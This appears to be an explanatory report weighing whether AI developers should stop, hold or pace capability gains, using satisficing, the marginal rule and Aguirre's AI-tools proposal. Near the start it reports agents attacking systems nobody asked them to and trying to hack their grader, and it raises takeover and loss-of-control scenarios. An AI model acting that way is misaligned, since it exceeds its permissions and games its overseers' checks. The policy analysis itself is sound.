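# Whether AI developers should stop at a sufficient level of capability or continue

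## The choice between stopping and continuing

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete by building new models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each new model can usually do more than the last. Models already help people write software, run businesses and look for treatments for disease. Developers expect the next ones to help more, and many also expect them to be more dangerous. A developer therefore has to decide whether to build the next model and, if so, how soon and on what conditions.

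In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, described both sides of this decision. He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth, but that there were also risks of losing control of AI systems, of misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and of serious economic disruption. He had in mind an incident in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet.

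The size of AI's benefits matters in deciding whether to stop, although debate about slowing AI usually focuses on the size of the dangers. If AI at some level already supplies most of what people want from it, the next model would bring less benefit to justify its risks, and a developer might reasonably decide to stop. But a developer that stops early gives up the largest benefits if those require more capable AI.

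### Levels of capability

*Capability* means how well an AI system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. *Expert-level AI* is about as good as the top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. *Superintelligence* greatly exceeds the best people at nearly all of that work. Writers often use these terms loosely, which matters when someone proposes a limit, because a developer that promises to stop short of superintelligence may still build AI that a ban on AGI would prohibit.

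*AI tools* are systems that are narrow or that act only under close human direction. They differ from AGI in kind more than in degree, so a system that far outperforms any person at its one task may still be a tool.

*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Amodei treats it as a spectrum, in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. At the mild end, developers have for years used models to write code for filtering data or to make the arithmetic on their chips more efficient. At the far end, a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding, and the successor would build the next. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. This possibility complicates any decision about "one more model", because a model good at AI research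 is both a product and a way to build the next one sooner, so a developer that agrees to build one more may end up building several.

### Stopping, holding and pacing

News reports tend to use "pause" for any decision not to advance AI as fast as possible, so the word covers at least three different policies. *Stopping* means ending the pursuit of greater capability with no plan to resume. *Holding* means staying at a level of capability until a stated condition, such as proof of safety, is met. *Pacing* means continuing to raise capability, but more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. All three allow a developer to keep selling and applying the models it has.

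In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. Pacing, he writes, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take adequate time to align their models (get them to behave as intended) and safeguard them, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. In a reply to Amodei, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, recommends instead that developers pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate, and that nobody build AI that threatens human existence until people know with high confidence how to do it safely.

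Holds and pacing differ in practice when the evidence is unclear. A developer under a hold stays where it is until somebody shows that moving is safe, while a developer under pacing moves anyway, a little later than it otherwise would have. Schemes with gates fall in between. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that developers pass each capability threshold only after showing adequate safeguards. Such a gate amounts to pacing if the safeguards take a month and to a hold if they take ten years. A hold whose condition nobody can ever satisfy is in effect a stop. Readers therefore learn rather little from a proposal's label until its sponsor says what the condition is and who judges whether a developer has met it.

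Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, attributes developers' preference for pacing to a "collective fatalism in the industry" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. On this view, someone will eventually invent any technology that is possible, so an indefinite pause is impractical and the most anyone can do is slow its arrival. This reasoning counts against stopping permanently or holding with no end in sight, but much less against a hold that ends when researchers satisfy a condition achievable within a few years.

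### Danger, need and profit

A developer might decline to build a more capable model because the model would be too dangerous, because nobody needs it, or because it would not be profitable. People often give these reasons together, but the reasons support different policies.

A little notation helps to keep them apart. Suppose the next model would bring society an extra benefit *b* and cost *c* to build and run. Suppose it would also add a probability *p* of *catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and that the loss in that event would be *L*. On the simplest accounting, society gains from the model only if

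*b* > *pL* + *c*.

Someone who thinks the model is too dangerous believes that *pL* is large, and someone who thinks it is unnecessary believes that *b* is small. But a developer makes money if its revenue exceeds *c*, whatever the values of *b* and *pL*.

In a hypothetical case, *L* is 10,000 units and *p* is one in a thousand, so the expected loss is 10. The model costs another 5, for a total of 15. If the extra benefit is 40, society should want the model. If earlier models have already delivered most of what people wanted and the extra benefit is only 12, society should not want it, even though the danger is unchanged. But a developer that can sell the model for 8 still makes a profit of 3.

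Sufficiency, the subject of the following chapters, is about *b*. A *sufficient level* of capability is one whose benefits are judged good enough that more capability is not worth its added risk or cost. So the definition also depends on the other two reasons, risk and cost. If more capability were free and perfectly safe, even a trivial benefit would justify it, and "we have enough" would be a weak argument for stopping. That argument gets stronger as the risk or cost grows. Conversely, the more a further model could benefit people, the more risk a developer can justify taking to build it.

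The reasons for stopping also differ in how long they last. Safety research can lower *p*, the chance of disaster, so an objection based on danger supports waiting, through a hold or pacing, more than it supports stopping for good. Amodei stresses this. He rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how carefully developers build and how well societies govern them. He is right that a fixed *p* is a poor model, but that doesn't determine how long to wait. Lifland also thinks the risk can fall with work, but expects that making it very small would take many years of slowdown. An objection based on lack of need lasts longer, since safety research doesn't create a need for a model. An objection based on cost may disappear as soon as computing gets cheaper.

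### AI in December 2026

The urgency of this decision depends on how capable AI already is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks capability by time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. A model with an eight-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes an expert eight hours. This does not mean that the model works for eight hours, or that it can do everything an expert does in a day.

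The best models have passed that mark. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. If that rate continued, the measured length would reach around ten weeks of work by late 2027.

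Progress has varied by type of task, which the single number does not show. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success and works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR also tested the models on work that calls for judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By the definitions above, present models are therefore not expert-level AI, even though they outdo most experts at some things.

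Much of the work that AI models do well is part of building AI. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that four years ago models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code the big AI companies use. Writing most of the code doesn't necessarily mean doing most of the research. To find out how much difference AI assistance makes, a small METR team studied Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team reviewed internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

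This estimate is the best public evidence that recursive self-improvement has begun in earnest, but it is shaky. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

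Even so, the estimate moved forecasts sharply. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' timelines had shortened only slightly. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interpreted METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Eighty percent of a doubling, on a multiplicative scale, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Under even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

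All of the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the best human team in the world without AI. The forecasters also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would meet or slightly exceed the standard for expert-level AI.

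The forecasters' full model, fitted to METR's 1.7 figure, gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, so that date depends on the accuracy of METR's estimate. Some of their simpler methods do not use METR's figure. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating developers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The forecasters acknowledge that self-reports may well be too optimistic. The models' poor judgment is also a reason to expect later dates, since choosing what to research next requires judgment. A reader who heavily discounts METR's estimate might expect the milestone a year or more later, but would still have little reason to consider it remote.

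The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. It describes what happens if developers choose to continue at full speed, so it cannot show that they have no choice. It does imply that a developer that intends to stop at expert level may have a year or two to say what that level is and how it will recognise it.

### Four answers

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that developers should stop at AI tools and not build autonomous general AI. The AI Futures Project would stop at expert-level AI until more capable AI is shown to be safe. In *AI 2040*, the scenario it recommends, the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Amodei would continue more slowly, and so would OpenAI's leaders, who call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in *People must remain in control of the future* while asking for limits on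 superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the main argument for continuing soon, which is that more capable AI might save people now alive who would die during a long delay.

Aguirre and Bostrom disagree most about what less capable systems can deliver. Aguirre thinks tools can supply most of what people hope to get from AI. Bostrom's argument works only if they cannot, because a person whom existing AI could save does not need a superintelligence.

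## What counts as enough

Even if Aguirre and Bostrom agreed about what AI tools can deliver, they might disagree about whether that was enough. "Enough" may mean that a tool meets a target, that the drawbacks of the next improvement would outweigh its benefits, or that people now have what they need. These claims can lead to opposite advice about the same AI model.

### Satisficing

A person selling a house often gets offers one at a time and has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon described a seller who decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer above it. Psychologists call such a target an *aspiration level*. Simon developed this account of choice in that paper and another in 1956, and in his Nobel lecture (1978) he called it *satisficing*. The chooser searches until an option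 meets the aspiration level, then takes it.

Simon argued that a seller could reasonably accept $16,000 even though $25,000 is a better price, because the seller may never have both offers at once, and refusing $16,000 means gambling that a better offer will come. He added that if each extra dollar matters less than the one before, simply dividing prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory may be a good enough approximation. Looking for a satisfactory option also takes much less thought than looking for the best one. A chess player looking eight moves ahead for each side faces about 10^24 legal sequences, but in two positions Simon tried, a player looking only for a clearly good move could get by with examining fewer than 100.

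Satisficing is most useful when nobody can calculate the best option. In the 1930s Simon studied how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds and found two managers who continually disagreed over how to divide money between upkeep and play supervision. His economics textbooks implied that they should balance the return on the last dollar in each use. He concluded that they did not do this "because, intellectually, they couldn't". Nobody could measure what a dollar achieved in either use, and the managers had different ideas of what a playground was for. AI developers are in much the same position. No one can reliably measure how much good each increase in capability does, and a cancer patient and a software company want different things from AI. An observable target, such as a list of diseases for which AI has helped to find treatments, at least gives developers a basis for deciding whether to stop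 or continue.

The chooser can also set several targets at once. In Simon's version, an option is satisfactory only if it reaches a minimum on every dimension that matters, so nobody has to agree on how much of one good to trade for another. A government could require that AI deliver certain medical benefits and that its chance of causing a catastrophe stay below one in a thousand, without deciding how much benefit would offset a risk of extinction. OpenAI's proposed gates, which require adequate safeguards at each capability threshold, amount to satisficing about safety, but they don't specify how much benefit is enough.

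If no option meets all the minimums, the chooser has to lower one of them or look for new options. Simon once gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They were very reluctant to limit themselves to the options he gave them, and tried to invent others that depended less on the uncertain event. Holding and pacing are new options of this kind, for people who dislike both stopping AI and racing ahead with it.

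Aspiration levels also change, which makes them difficult to use as stopping points. Simon suggested that they rise when people easily find satisfactory options and fall when people struggle to. He considered this useful because it helps ensure that some options are satisfactory, but not too many. But if customers and engineers come to regard each new model as ordinary within a year, a developer's idea of "enough" will rise as fast as its models improve, and the developer will never stop. A developer that means to stop at a target has to set it in advance and make it hard to revise.

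### The marginal rule

In an appendix, Simon worked out how high the seller's target should be if she knows the probability of every future offer. The lowest price she should accept today equals the average price she would get by refusing today's offer and choosing as well as possible afterwards. She can find it by working backwards from the last day. Suppose she is certain to be able to sell for $14,000 on the last day, and the day before will bring an offer of either $12,000 or $18,000, with equal odds. On that earlier day she should refuse $12,000 and accept $18,000, so she will get $16,000 on average if she waits until then. The day before that, she should therefore refuse anything below $16,000.

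For this seller, "enough" means "at least as good as going on". This is the idea behind the *marginal rule* of taking the next step only while its expected gain exceeds its expected loss. Simon doubted that real sellers could follow the rule exactly, because they would need almost complete information about future offers. He expected them to start with a high price, see what offers came in and adjust the price.

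In a house sale, a seller who refuses an offer still has the house, but a developer that builds a more capable AI model may destroy what earlier models have already achieved. The burglar problem, a textbook exercise by the statistician Thomas Ferguson, is a closer match. In *Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1*, the burglar's fortune is his initial wealth plus the proceeds of every burglary, but it falls to zero if the police ever catch him. Suppose he has a 90% chance of getting away with each burglary, which brings in 10 units on average. If his fortune is *y*, his expected fortune after one more burglary is 0.9(*y* + 10), which exceeds *y* only while *y* is below 90. He should retire once he has 90 units because he has more to lose, even though burglary is as safe and lucrative as it was when he started.

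The same reasoning gives a rule for AI. Let *v* be the value of staying at the present level of capability and *w* the value of reaching the next one. Let *x* be the probability that the step causes a catastrophe, and give catastrophe a value of zero. Going on is then worth (1 − *x*)*w* on average, so the developer should take the step only if (1 − *x*)*w* > *v*, or

*x* < 1 − *v*/*w*.

This is the earlier inequality, *b* > *pL* + *c*, without the cost *c*. The extra benefit *b* is *w* − *v*, and the loss *L* is all of *w*. The highest acceptable risk depends on the ratio of *v* to *w*. If the next level is twice as valuable as the present one, the developer can accept a risk of up to 50%. If it is only 1% more valuable, the limit is just under 1%.

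In a hypothetical series, four levels of capability are worth 100, 150, 170 and 180. Each step up adds less value than the one before and is more dangerous.

| Step | Risk of catastrophe | Highest acceptable risk | Expected value of going on | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 150 | 2% | 33.3% | 147 | 100 |
| 150 to 170 | 5% | 11.8% | 161.5 | 150 |
| 170 to 180 | 10% | 5.6% | 162 | 170 |

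The developer should continue to the level worth 170 and stop there. The last step, from 170 to 180, is riskier than the one before it and also gains too little. Even at a 6% risk, which would have been acceptable one step earlier, the gain would be too small to justify what the developer would be risking.

But suppose there is a fifth level, worth 1,000, and reaching it from the fourth carries another 10% risk. From the level worth 170, the chance of surviving both steps is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so going all the way is worth 810. The developer should now go on, even though moving to the level worth 180 and stopping there would still be worse than staying at 170.

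The burglar only needs to look one burglary ahead. His average haul stays the same while his fortune grows, so once another burglary is not worth the risk, no later one will be either. A developer can't safely assume the same about AI. Looking one step ahead gives the right answer if benefits keep levelling off, but it could lead a developer to stop too early if benefits level off for a while and then shoot up.

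The decision therefore depends on how benefits grow at the upper end of the scale, which developers know least about. The fifth level only has to be worth more than about 210 to change the answer, since 81% of 210 is just over 170. Even a small chance of a very large benefit can outweigh good evidence that benefits are shrinking. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the fifth level is worth 1,000, and otherwise it is worth no more than the fourth. Its average value is then 221, and 81% of that is 179, which is still more than 170.

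Many people would find this conclusion hard to accept, since it commits the developer to a 19% chance of catastrophe. They could object to valuing catastrophe at zero. If the values in the example count only the benefits of AI, catastrophe belongs well below zero, because it would also destroy everything people had before AI. At −1,000, the step from 150 to 170 is not worth taking on its own. But continuing from 170 to the fifth level still has an expected value of 620. Stopping at 170 is the better choice only if catastrophe is worth less than about −3,370. Whether it is that bad depends partly on how much weight future generations deserve.

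The example also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose that a few years of safety research would cut the risk of each of the last two steps from 10% to 2%. Continuing to the fifth level would then be worth 960 instead of 810, so the developer should wait unless the delay would reduce that value by more than 150. The high value of the fifth level is a reason not to stop, but it also increases the benefit of waiting, because a failure would lose more.

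### A moral threshold

The marginal rule adds up benefits without regard to who gets them. In "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked instead whether each person has enough. He argued that economic equality does not matter in itself. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but there are only 40 units. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. Frankfurt concluded that what matters morally is that people have enough, whether or not they have the same amount. He called this the *doctrine of sufficiency*.

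For Frankfurt, a person can have enough even if more could still be useful. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) describes his standard as reasonable contentment, which doesn't depend on what other people have and can vary with a person's aims and circumstances. The article also finds critical problems in Frankfurt's original arguments for the doctrine. The standard is hard to apply to a whole society because someone has to judge when contentment is reasonable, and people just below the line may differ very little from people just above it.

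Frankfurt was writing about money, so applying his standard to AI takes some care. A model that could in principle meet everyone's needs does not necessarily provide enough. If an existing system can diagnose a disease but most patients have no access to it, a more capable system may do less for them than a clinic and an internet connection. The threshold then gives developers and governments a reason to widen access to existing AI.

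The doctrine of sufficiency can also be an argument for continuing. A healthy person with a comfortable income might reasonably be content with the AI of 2026, but a person dying of a disease that has no cure yet has less reason to be. If only more capable AI could find the cure in time, that person does not yet have enough. Anyone who uses the doctrine to justify a stopping level has to show that less capable AI can meet such urgent needs, or that the danger to everyone else outweighs them.

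### Declining a better option

Suppose the next model would be better than the present one even after accounting for its risks and costs. Could a developer still reasonably turn it down because the present one is good enough? Simon's example of a house seller doesn't answer this question, because the seller takes $16,000 without knowing whether a better offer will come. The harder case is a seller who has both offers in hand and takes the lower one.

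The philosopher Michael Slote argued in 1984 that it can be rational to choose what is good enough over something better. One of his examples is a fairy-tale hero who has a single wish and asks only for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life, though he could just as easily have asked for far more. Slote saw nothing irrational in this, since a moderate person may not care to have more than enough. He extended the point to morality with the example of a hotel manager who finds a stranded family at the door and gives them the first cabin on the list that is large enough and in good repair, without checking whether a nicer one is free. The manager has surely done nothing wrong, so perhaps morality demands only good enough results. Philosophers call this view *satisficing consequentialism*. Consequentialism is the theory that the rightness of an act depends on its results.

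In a reply published with Slote's paper, Philip Pettit objected that a person who judges one option better thereby has a reason to choose it. If nothing counts in favour of the worse option, choosing it is irrational by that person's own standards. The people in the examples, however, may have reasons to take less. The hero may think great wealth would spoil his family, in which case he does not really regard it as better, and the manager saves time by not reading the whole list. Testing Slote's view properly requires removing all such reasons, and then it is much harder to see why anyone would take less.

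"Good enough" is also ambiguous, since it can mean good in itself or close to the best available. In the example above, the level worth 170 is about 94% as good as the best available if the scale ends at 180, but only 17% if it ends at 1,000. A developer who means "close to the best" therefore has to know about the upper end of the scale, as the marginal rule also requires. One who means "good in itself" can stop without knowing this, but may be giving up most of what AI could offer.

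In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulated several moral versions of the view and argued that each permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose 170 counts as enough and a company is about to reach 180 in complete safety. A saboteur who wrecks its computers keeps the world at 170. That is still enough, so on the simplest version of satisficing the saboteur has done nothing wrong, even though the sabotage made everyone worse off for no reason.

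Some defenders reply that people may fall short of the best only when doing better would require a personal sacrifice, but Bradley argues that this does not rescue the theory. According to Slater's *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, Richard Yetter Chappell instead limits how much willpower a situation can demand, and requires people to do at least as much good as they could with that much effort. Wrecking the computers would then be wrong, since leaving them alone takes no effort. Slater rejects this version too, and criticizes satisficing again in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* Slater says philosophers have widely rejected satisficing consequentialism for more than twenty years.

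Philosophers developed satisficing consequentialism to make morality less demanding, for example by allowing people to keep some of their money when giving it all away would do more good. AI developers hardly need this relief. Most are eager to build the next model, and stopping would probably take them more willpower than continuing.

Bradley's objection is stronger against a government ban than against a single developer's decision to stop, because a ban also prevents other developers from continuing. A ban would resemble the sabotage if its only justification were that existing AI is good enough. But people who propose bans usually argue that more capable AI is so dangerous that developing it would be worse on average than keeping what exists now. That argument relies on the marginal rule, and Pettit and Bradley could be right about everything without refuting it.

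### Which account each position needs

Aguirre's proposal to stop at AI tools comes closest to relying on sufficiency, if the benefits he expects from tools cover urgent needs such as medical treatment. He expects tools to deliver most of AI's benefits but not all, so he also needs the marginal rule to show that the rest are not worth the danger of autonomous general AI.

The AI Futures Project proposes a temporary hold at expert-level AI, so it does not have to claim that this level is enough. Its argument applies the marginal rule with a value of *x* that falls as safety work proceeds. Proof of safety acts as an aspiration level, because developers would resume work once the evidence was good enough, even if some risk remained.

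Amodei also applies the rule but expects *x* to fall sooner, so evidence about how fast safety work succeeds could in principle bring the two sides closer.

Bostrom applies the marginal rule to the whole increase in capability and values each outcome by how long people now alive can expect to live. In the example's terms, his argument requires something like the fifth level.

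## The case for stopping at AI tools

People who want more capable AI usually name particular benefits, such as earlier diagnosis of cancer, new medicines and cheaper energy. It isn't obvious that any of these requires a machine that can also run a company, choose its own projects and work for weeks without supervision. If more limited machines can deliver nearly all of these benefits, a developer that builds the more capable kind takes on most of the danger for a small part of the benefit.

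The most developed version of this argument comes from Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he called on governments to prevent AGI and superintelligence, and on developers to build tools instead.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre thinks "human-level AI" is a poor name for what developers should avoid, because people vary widely in ability and AI models are far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. He instead describes AI systems by their *autonomy* (how independently they act), *generality* (how wide a range of tasks they can take on) and *intelligence* (how well they perform those tasks). He defines full AGI as a system that is high in all three and can do roughly everything that human minds do, at least as well as top experts and without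 help.

Most useful AI has lacked at least one of these properties. AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players but can only play Go. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only on the road. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject is general and often highly competent, but a person has to decide what to do with its answers. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw and full AGI to a pet tiger. He thinks systems with two of the properties need careful management, though he doesn't consider them inherently unsafe.

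People have a way to stay in control of an AI system that lacks generality, autonomy or human-level competence. They can predict what kind of thing a narrow system will do. A chess program may find a move that no human would, but it won't start trading shares. People can ignore a passive system's advice, and they can usually catch the mistakes of a system less competent than they are. Full AGI has all three properties, so it removes all these checks. An employer would also need full AGI to replace people altogether instead of helping them work.

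Even AGI that obeyed its owners perfectly would be dangerous, because it could let a few companies or governments take over much of the economy, and a rival state might go to war to prevent that. Aguirre also doubts that the obedience would last. Developers plan to have each AI model help align the next, more capable one. He compares this to a fern that gets a first-grader to look after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each handover may seem to work, but General Motors will do what the fern wants only as far as its executives and shareholders happen to care about ferns.

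The comparison leaves out that developers can test and retrain each model, while a first-grader cannot do this to a second-grader. The warning is fair if testing stops working once a model understands much more than its testers, but nobody yet knows whether that will happen.

### Limits on computation and liability

Aguirre wants a hard cap on computation to prevent superintelligence. Computation is only a rough measure of capability, but inspectors can check it. Governments would start by forbidding any AI system to use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in total, or more than 10^20 per second. In early 2025 developers were training leading models with 10^25 to 10^26 operations, so the first limit left room for larger models. Aguirre estimated that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, needed about 10^20 operations per second to solve abstract puzzles as fast as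 a competent person. Under the second limit, a system no more efficient than o3 could therefore solve such puzzles at human speed, but not a hundred times faster.

He thinks governments could enforce the cap because AI chips come from so few places. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them. Chipmakers could design chips that can't connect to unapproved chips or that stop working when a licence expires. A regulator could check where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message, since no signal travels faster than light. China and the United States would first each have to decide against superintelligence, then agree on how to verify that everyone complies.

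Aguirre himself says that no fixed cap would work for long. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI followed that trend, the requirement would fall about a hundredfold in five years, and a system that needed 10^27 operations in 2025 would need about 10^25 in 2030.

A cap this loose would probably not prevent AGI either, so Aguirre relies on liability and licensing for that. Developers whose systems combine all three properties would be *strictly liable* for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Courts already apply this standard to explosives and wild animals. Executives could face personal and even criminal liability, and a judge could order a company to stop. A developer could return to the ordinary rules by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or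 that people can reliably control it. Regulators would also license AI in tiers and demand numerical safety guarantees before anyone built the most capable systems.

Liability alone could not prevent the largest harms. In a hypothetical case, AGI would earn a company $50 billion a year more than tools would, but would carry a 1% annual chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, so society should want the company to stick to tools. But a company worth $1 trillion can't pay more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion a year, and it builds the AGI. Nobody could be held liable after human extinction. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong instrument for risks on this scale, and proposes it mainly because legislators could act on it quickly while they set up the licensing system.

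### What to build instead

The tools Aguirre would allow include general assistants at about human level, highly intelligent systems that only answer questions, and combinations of limited AI systems and ordinary software that people can monitor. People would make the important decisions. If a system acts alone, its developer would have to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that figure, as engineers do for other safety-critical machines. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof will eventually provide such guarantees, though when he wrote, it worked only for fairly short programs.

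Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping at AI tools. Fields such as physics and medicine already have human researchers, and good tools would make them faster. People have also barely begun to use the AI they have. Aguirre quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought that models the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth without any larger ones.

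The writer Karl von Wendt made a bolder case for narrow systems in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*. Cars can't fly and planes are useless for a trip to the supermarket, yet specialised machines have produced a world that would seem magical to someone from the seventeenth century. Von Wendt expects the same of specialised AI, and thinks it would be far easier to control than AGI. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so it has no reason to protect itself or seek power.

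Von Wendt concedes that narrow systems might cost more to develop than one self-improving AI, that they could never match an aligned superintelligence, and that enough of them combined might form something like AGI. One reader of the essay likened general AI to stem cells, which can become any tissue but are especially prone to turn cancerous. The body keeps only about one stem cell for every 150 million specialised cells. The comparison also suggests a difficulty, because just as specialised cells all descend from stem cells, many small, specialised AI models come from larger general models that developers had to build first.

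Microsoft has adopted part of this programme. Its contract with OpenAI used to bar it from pursuing AGI and limit the size of the models it could train (Fortune, 2025). After those restrictions ended, Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI business. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) described AI that would tackle particular problems, mostly within one field, with real limits on its autonomy. Suleyman expected this to bring "almost all the benefits of AI" without the most extreme risks. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

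Suleyman's main example is medicine. MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system for diagnosis, solved 85% of a set of very hard cases from a medical journal, and he said doctors solve about 20% at best. For Aguirre, a system can far outperform people in one field and still be a tool. But Suleyman also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, act and be productive, and it is hard to see how that companion could be narrow. The more it does on its user's behalf, the closer it comes to having all three of Aguirre's properties.

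The proposal with the most public support is less restrictive than Aguirre's. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The signatories on its release in October 2025 included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

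The Statement demands a hold, since it names conditions for resuming. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The Statement praises AI tools but does not mention AGI, so signing it is consistent with wanting developers to go on to expert-level AI.

The second condition would be hard to meet at present. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a national poll by the institute in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported continued development without regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The 64% is the better figure, because the 95% seems to include everyone outside the 5%, even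 people who only want some regulation or have no opinion.

### What tools have delivered

The best evidence that a narrow tool can help patients comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or screening with AI. The AI system selected which scans needed one radiologist and which needed two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. False alarms were equally rare in both groups. Slightly fewer cancers surfaced between screenings in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the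 AI was missing dangerous tumours.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, adds that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI. The trial did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. Sánchez reports similar gains in colonoscopy. In one trial, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients when AI flagged suspicious tissue in real time, compared with 40.4% without it.

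The standard example in basic science is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Working out one shape in the laboratory often took a year or more. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold*, report that DeepMind has released predictions for over 200 million proteins and that more than three million researchers have used them. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold required about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. It has also made human experimenters more productive, as he hopes tools will. An independent analysis found that researchers who used it submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, although the most productive laboratories may simply have adopted it first. These are gains in research, and turning a predicted shape into a medicine still takes much more work.

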